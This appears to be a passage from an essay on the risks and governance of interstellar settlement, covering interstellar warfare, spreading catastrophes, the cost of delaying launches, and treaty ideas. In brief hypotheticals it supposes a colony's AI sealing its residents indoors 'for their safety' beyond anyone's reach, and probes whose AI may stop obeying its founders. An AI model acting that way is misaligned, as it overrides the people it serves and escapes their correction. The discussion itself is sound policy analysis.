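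Ćirković also objects that Torres's argument would apply to Earth as well. Technology would create very different kinds of minds here too, and they could reach one another far more easily. If diversity inevitably led to war, a government would have to suppress diversity everywhere, and Ćirković blames such suppression for many of history's worst atrocities. Fenwick similarly complains that Deudney says too little about the coercion it would take to keep everyone on Earth.

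Colonies run by AI need not become as different from one another as Torres fears if the founders send copies of the same AI to every star. But a colony could not verify from light years away that its neighbour was still running the AI it was launched with.

### Attack and defence between stars

A fearful colony has less reason to strike first if the strike would probably fail. Millidge examines whether it would by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilisation that uses the energy of its whole galaxy, and concludes that defence would take far fewer resources than attack.

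A laser gives no warning, because its light is the first sign of the attack. But attackers in Andromeda would see their targets as they had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random. Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light could correct their aim on the way, but the defenders would have time to spot them and would only need to blind their sensors and push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, with its exhaust pointing at the defenders, and then fight an enemy with factories nearby.

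Much of this advantage comes from the distance between galaxies, so it would be smaller between neighbouring stars. Light from the launch of a projectile travelling from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would reach the Milky Way about 280,000 years before the projectile. If the projectile came from Alpha Centauri, the light would reach the Solar System only about six months before it. A laser fired between these two systems would be aimed using information less than nine years old when the beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre a second could still be about 275,000 kilometres from its expected position by then, but a colony on the ground could not dodge.

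Millidge makes two main exceptions to the rule that an attacker would lose more than it gained from war: an attacker that hates the defender enough to accept a loss, and a defender that is still young and unprepared. A factory seed that has just landed is about as unprepared as a colony can be. An older colony would have a reason to attack early if it feared the new colony and knew that defeating it later would be almost impossible. Strong defences might therefore bring peace between mature colonies but make the years after each landing more dangerous.

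Easy defence would have another drawback, which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If nobody can take a star system by force, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill warns that even an allocation based on principle could go wrong if the principle were mistaken.

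The same would be true of an AI with the wrong aims. If a colony's AI sealed its residents indoors for their safety, people elsewhere might know for thousands of years without being able to stop it. Peace between colonies would protect such an AI as well as better colonies nearby.

### Catastrophes that spread

Some disasters might not require conquest. Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argued in June 2025 that settling other stars would probably end in a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation across the Galaxy. Possible causes include self-replicating weapons, an evil superintelligence, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a more stable state. The change would begin at one point and spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter it reached.

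According to Stone, the danger comes from having many actors over a long time. Suppose 100,000 independent actors can each cause such a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one does so in a year is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. Over ten years, it comes to 63 per cent, and over fifty years to more than 99 per cent. The reason need not be malice or carelessness. Stone thinks the likeliest motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the Galaxy.

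The calculation assumes that the actors are statistically independent, which requires more than having no common government. If all 100,000 ran copies of one AI that always made the same choice, either all of them would cause the catastrophe or none would, and the yearly chance would stay at one in a million. If they formed 1,000 independent groups whose members always acted alike, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Real copies would agree on some decisions and not on others. Sending the same AI everywhere would therefore reduce the risk that one colony does something uniquely reckless, but any flaw in that AI would be present in every colony.

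The chance also reaches certainty only if the risk persists. If better safeguards cut each actor's risk by 10 per cent every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would level off at about 63 per cent. The laws of physics could also limit the chance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible and, if it is, each actor has a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing it. The average risk per actor is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe can never exceed 10 per cent. Stone guesses there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible, and gives several more exotic dangers 10 or 20 per cent each.

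The risk to each colony also depends on whether a catastrophe can spread. If each catastrophe destroyed only the colony that caused it, 100,000 colonies would lose about one every ten years, and each colony would face a one-in-a-million risk each year. If it destroyed them all, every colony would face the full 9.5 per cent annual risk. Stone replies that nearly all the dangers on the list either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. That is true of vacuum decay, if it is possible, and no known defence could stop it. Self-replicating weapons, however, would have to travel, gather material and get past any lasers and telescopes the colonies had built.

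Dispersal protects people from disasters that don't spread. Globus lists asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and runaway technology as threats that could wipe out humanity if everyone lived on Earth. Settlements elsewhere could survive most of these and later repopulate the planet. Globus faults Deudney for never comparing a future with settlements to one without them.

The result of that comparison depends on how many worlds people settle. Suppose, for illustration, that in each century every world, including Earth, has a 1 per cent chance of being wiped out by a local disaster and a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a catastrophe that destroys all the worlds. The table shows the chance that all are lost within the same century.

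| Settled worlds | All die in local disasters | A spreading catastrophe starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | About 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | About 0.003% |
| 10 | Close to zero | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Close to zero | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Close to zero | 63% | 63% |

With these numbers, three worlds would be safest and 1,000 would be no safer than Earth alone. If no catastrophe could spread, every additional world would add safety. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the case for a few settlements is much stronger than the case for filling the Galaxy.

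Whether risk would eventually fall also matters for long-term planning. *Space settlement and the time of perils* discusses David Thorstad's argument that if many things threaten to destroy humanity, preventing one of them achieves less than it seems to, because another may destroy it soon afterwards. Preventing one would be worth much more if humanity were passing through an unusually dangerous period before a safer one. A few self-sufficient settlements might bring about that safer period, as long as they didn't create a danger that could reach everyone.

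A settlement can serve as a refuge only if it can survive without Earth. A Mars colony that still imported its chips might outlive Earth by only a few years. The independence that makes a colony hard to control therefore also makes it useful as a refuge.

### How soon probes could leave, and what waiting would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation that already spanned the stars could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe relatively easily. In their scheme, as summarised in *Relativistic Colonization*, one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe then copies itself and sends the copies to every star in its new galaxy. According to *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), the whole project takes only the resources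 needed to launch the first spacecraft, because the settlers do the rest of the work.

MacAskill estimates that sending small probes at close to the speed of light to all these places, including every star system in the Milky Way, would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. But one hour of the Sun's output is about two billion years' worth of humanity's present energy use, so people would first need an enormous industry in space to collect it, probably one that built most of itself.

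Opinions differ on when this might happen. Stone cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for a first interstellar mission. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suspects governments would have perhaps a few years between realising settlement was coming and seeing it begin.

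Waiting would cost very little as a share of what people could eventually reach. The universe is expanding at an increasing rate, so even a probe at nearly the speed of light could never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume varies with the cube of distance, so the share lost each year is about

3 / 16,500,000,000

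or one part in 5.5 billion. A delay of 1,000 years would lose about one part in 5.5 million. By this measure, it would be worth waiting 1,000 years to reduce the chance of ruining the whole project by one in a million.

The loss from delay looks much larger in absolute numbers. Torres reports Ćirković's calculation that about 10^46 people could come into existence every century if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Someone who thinks it is bad when possible happy lives never begin will see a century's delay as a huge loss. But they should see a failed settlement as far worse, since it could also prevent the lives of every later century.

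Delay does more harm if people need a colony as a refuge. Suppose Earth has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that only a self-sufficient colony would survive. Waiting 100 years would then mean about a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, which is more than 500,000 times the share of the universe lost in that time. This is a strong argument for settling the Moon or Mars early, but a much weaker one for going to other stars, because a colony on Mars would survive most of the disasters that Globus lists. Ćirković also says that settling the Solar System, the Galaxy and other galaxies should be treated as separate questions, and thinks the problems Torres raises apply least to the Solar System.

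Two other arguments for going early concern the stars. Ćirković warns that if humanity stays at home, other intelligent species may fill the universe with their own values. However, a delay of a few centuries would matter only if such a species were already close or about to arrive. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a rival that may be nearer, a hostile AI. Friendly AI might belong to companies, police forces or armies with no mandate to settle space, yet it might have to expand there to defend people. A ban on expansion could therefore be worse than no ban if only the friendly side obeyed it.

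Founders could change their plans after some launches. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri, while one at 10 per cent would take 44. The faster ship could leave 396 years later and arrive at the same time, carrying newer instructions or a better AI. Stone therefore doubts that a slow first launch would be the point of no return. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would be almost impossible to overtake, but MacAskill notes that it could build radio telescopes on arrival and listen for further instructions. Founders could then claim a star first and decide later what to do with it, if the AI still obeyed them.

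### Who would approve a launch, and who could stop one

People on one planet can still negotiate about all this. A guest in an 80,000 Hours interview points out that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so it may want to decide beforehand on some things that should hold for all its descendants.

MacAskill would delay large-scale settlement and resource extraction in space to keep options open. He suggests that countries might need multilateral approval before claiming or using resources there. New laws and treaties could also limit travel beyond the Solar System to missions that have international agreement, or to those whose scientific purpose others have verified. Without such rules, he expects that whoever seizes resources in space will keep them.

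A scientific exemption would be hard to apply to a self-replicating probe. Freitas's seed builds a factory whether its mission is to study a star or to claim it, and an AI could change its plans after arrival. Inspectors could much more easily verify that a probe carried no equipment for copying itself, and a rule requiring this would allow Hein and Baxter's Explorer but not their Founder.

MacAskill also wants major new rules to expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

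If a ban on interstellar launches has an expiry date and governments can't agree to renew it, someone may launch the day after it lapses, and no later law can call back a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. Governments could instead keep the old rule in force until they agreed on a new one. That would prevent a deadlock from ending the ban, but it would also let one government prolong the ban indefinitely by refusing to agree.

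Governments might accept a limit more readily if it applied only later. MacAskill suggests starting it at the beginning of an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement), or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The economic trigger would measure the wrong thing. Globus puts the space economy at $383.5 billion in 2017, almost half of 1 per cent of world output, and much of that came from satellite services. Growth in satellite television could therefore trigger the limit, while a single self-replicating seed would add almost nothing to the total. A better trigger might be the first factory in space that can make most of its own parts.

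SpaceX now puts more mass into orbit than all its competitors combined, and it needs a US licence for its launches, so the United States could block most of the world's traffic to space by itself. But the US government depends on SpaceX for many of its own missions, which would make it reluctant to restrain the company. MacAskill describes the current US position on private extraction of resources as very permissive.

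A country's share of the launch market would also matter less for a self-replicating colony than for ordinary cargo. The lunar seed factory NASA proposed in 1980 would have weighed 100 tonnes, so another country could launch something like it with a modest number of flights. A country that expected its rivals to do this would be tempted to launch first, especially if whoever reached a star could keep it for ever.

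Military threats might not prevent this. Stone considers a superpower that can reach other stars and a rival that can't. The rival could threaten nuclear war unless it received a share of the Galaxy. But its leaders would be risking their own destruction over stars they would never visit, so the first superpower would have little reason to believe the threat.

Control over rockets on Earth would matter even less once factories on the Moon or the asteroids could build spacecraft. Until then, chips might be the easiest thing to withhold. SpaceX's planned lunar factories would get theirs from Earth, and MacAskill notes that essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Those governments could supply chips for lunar industry on condition that nobody used it to launch a self-replicating probe without international approval. They would lose that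 power once factories on the Moon could make good enough chips.
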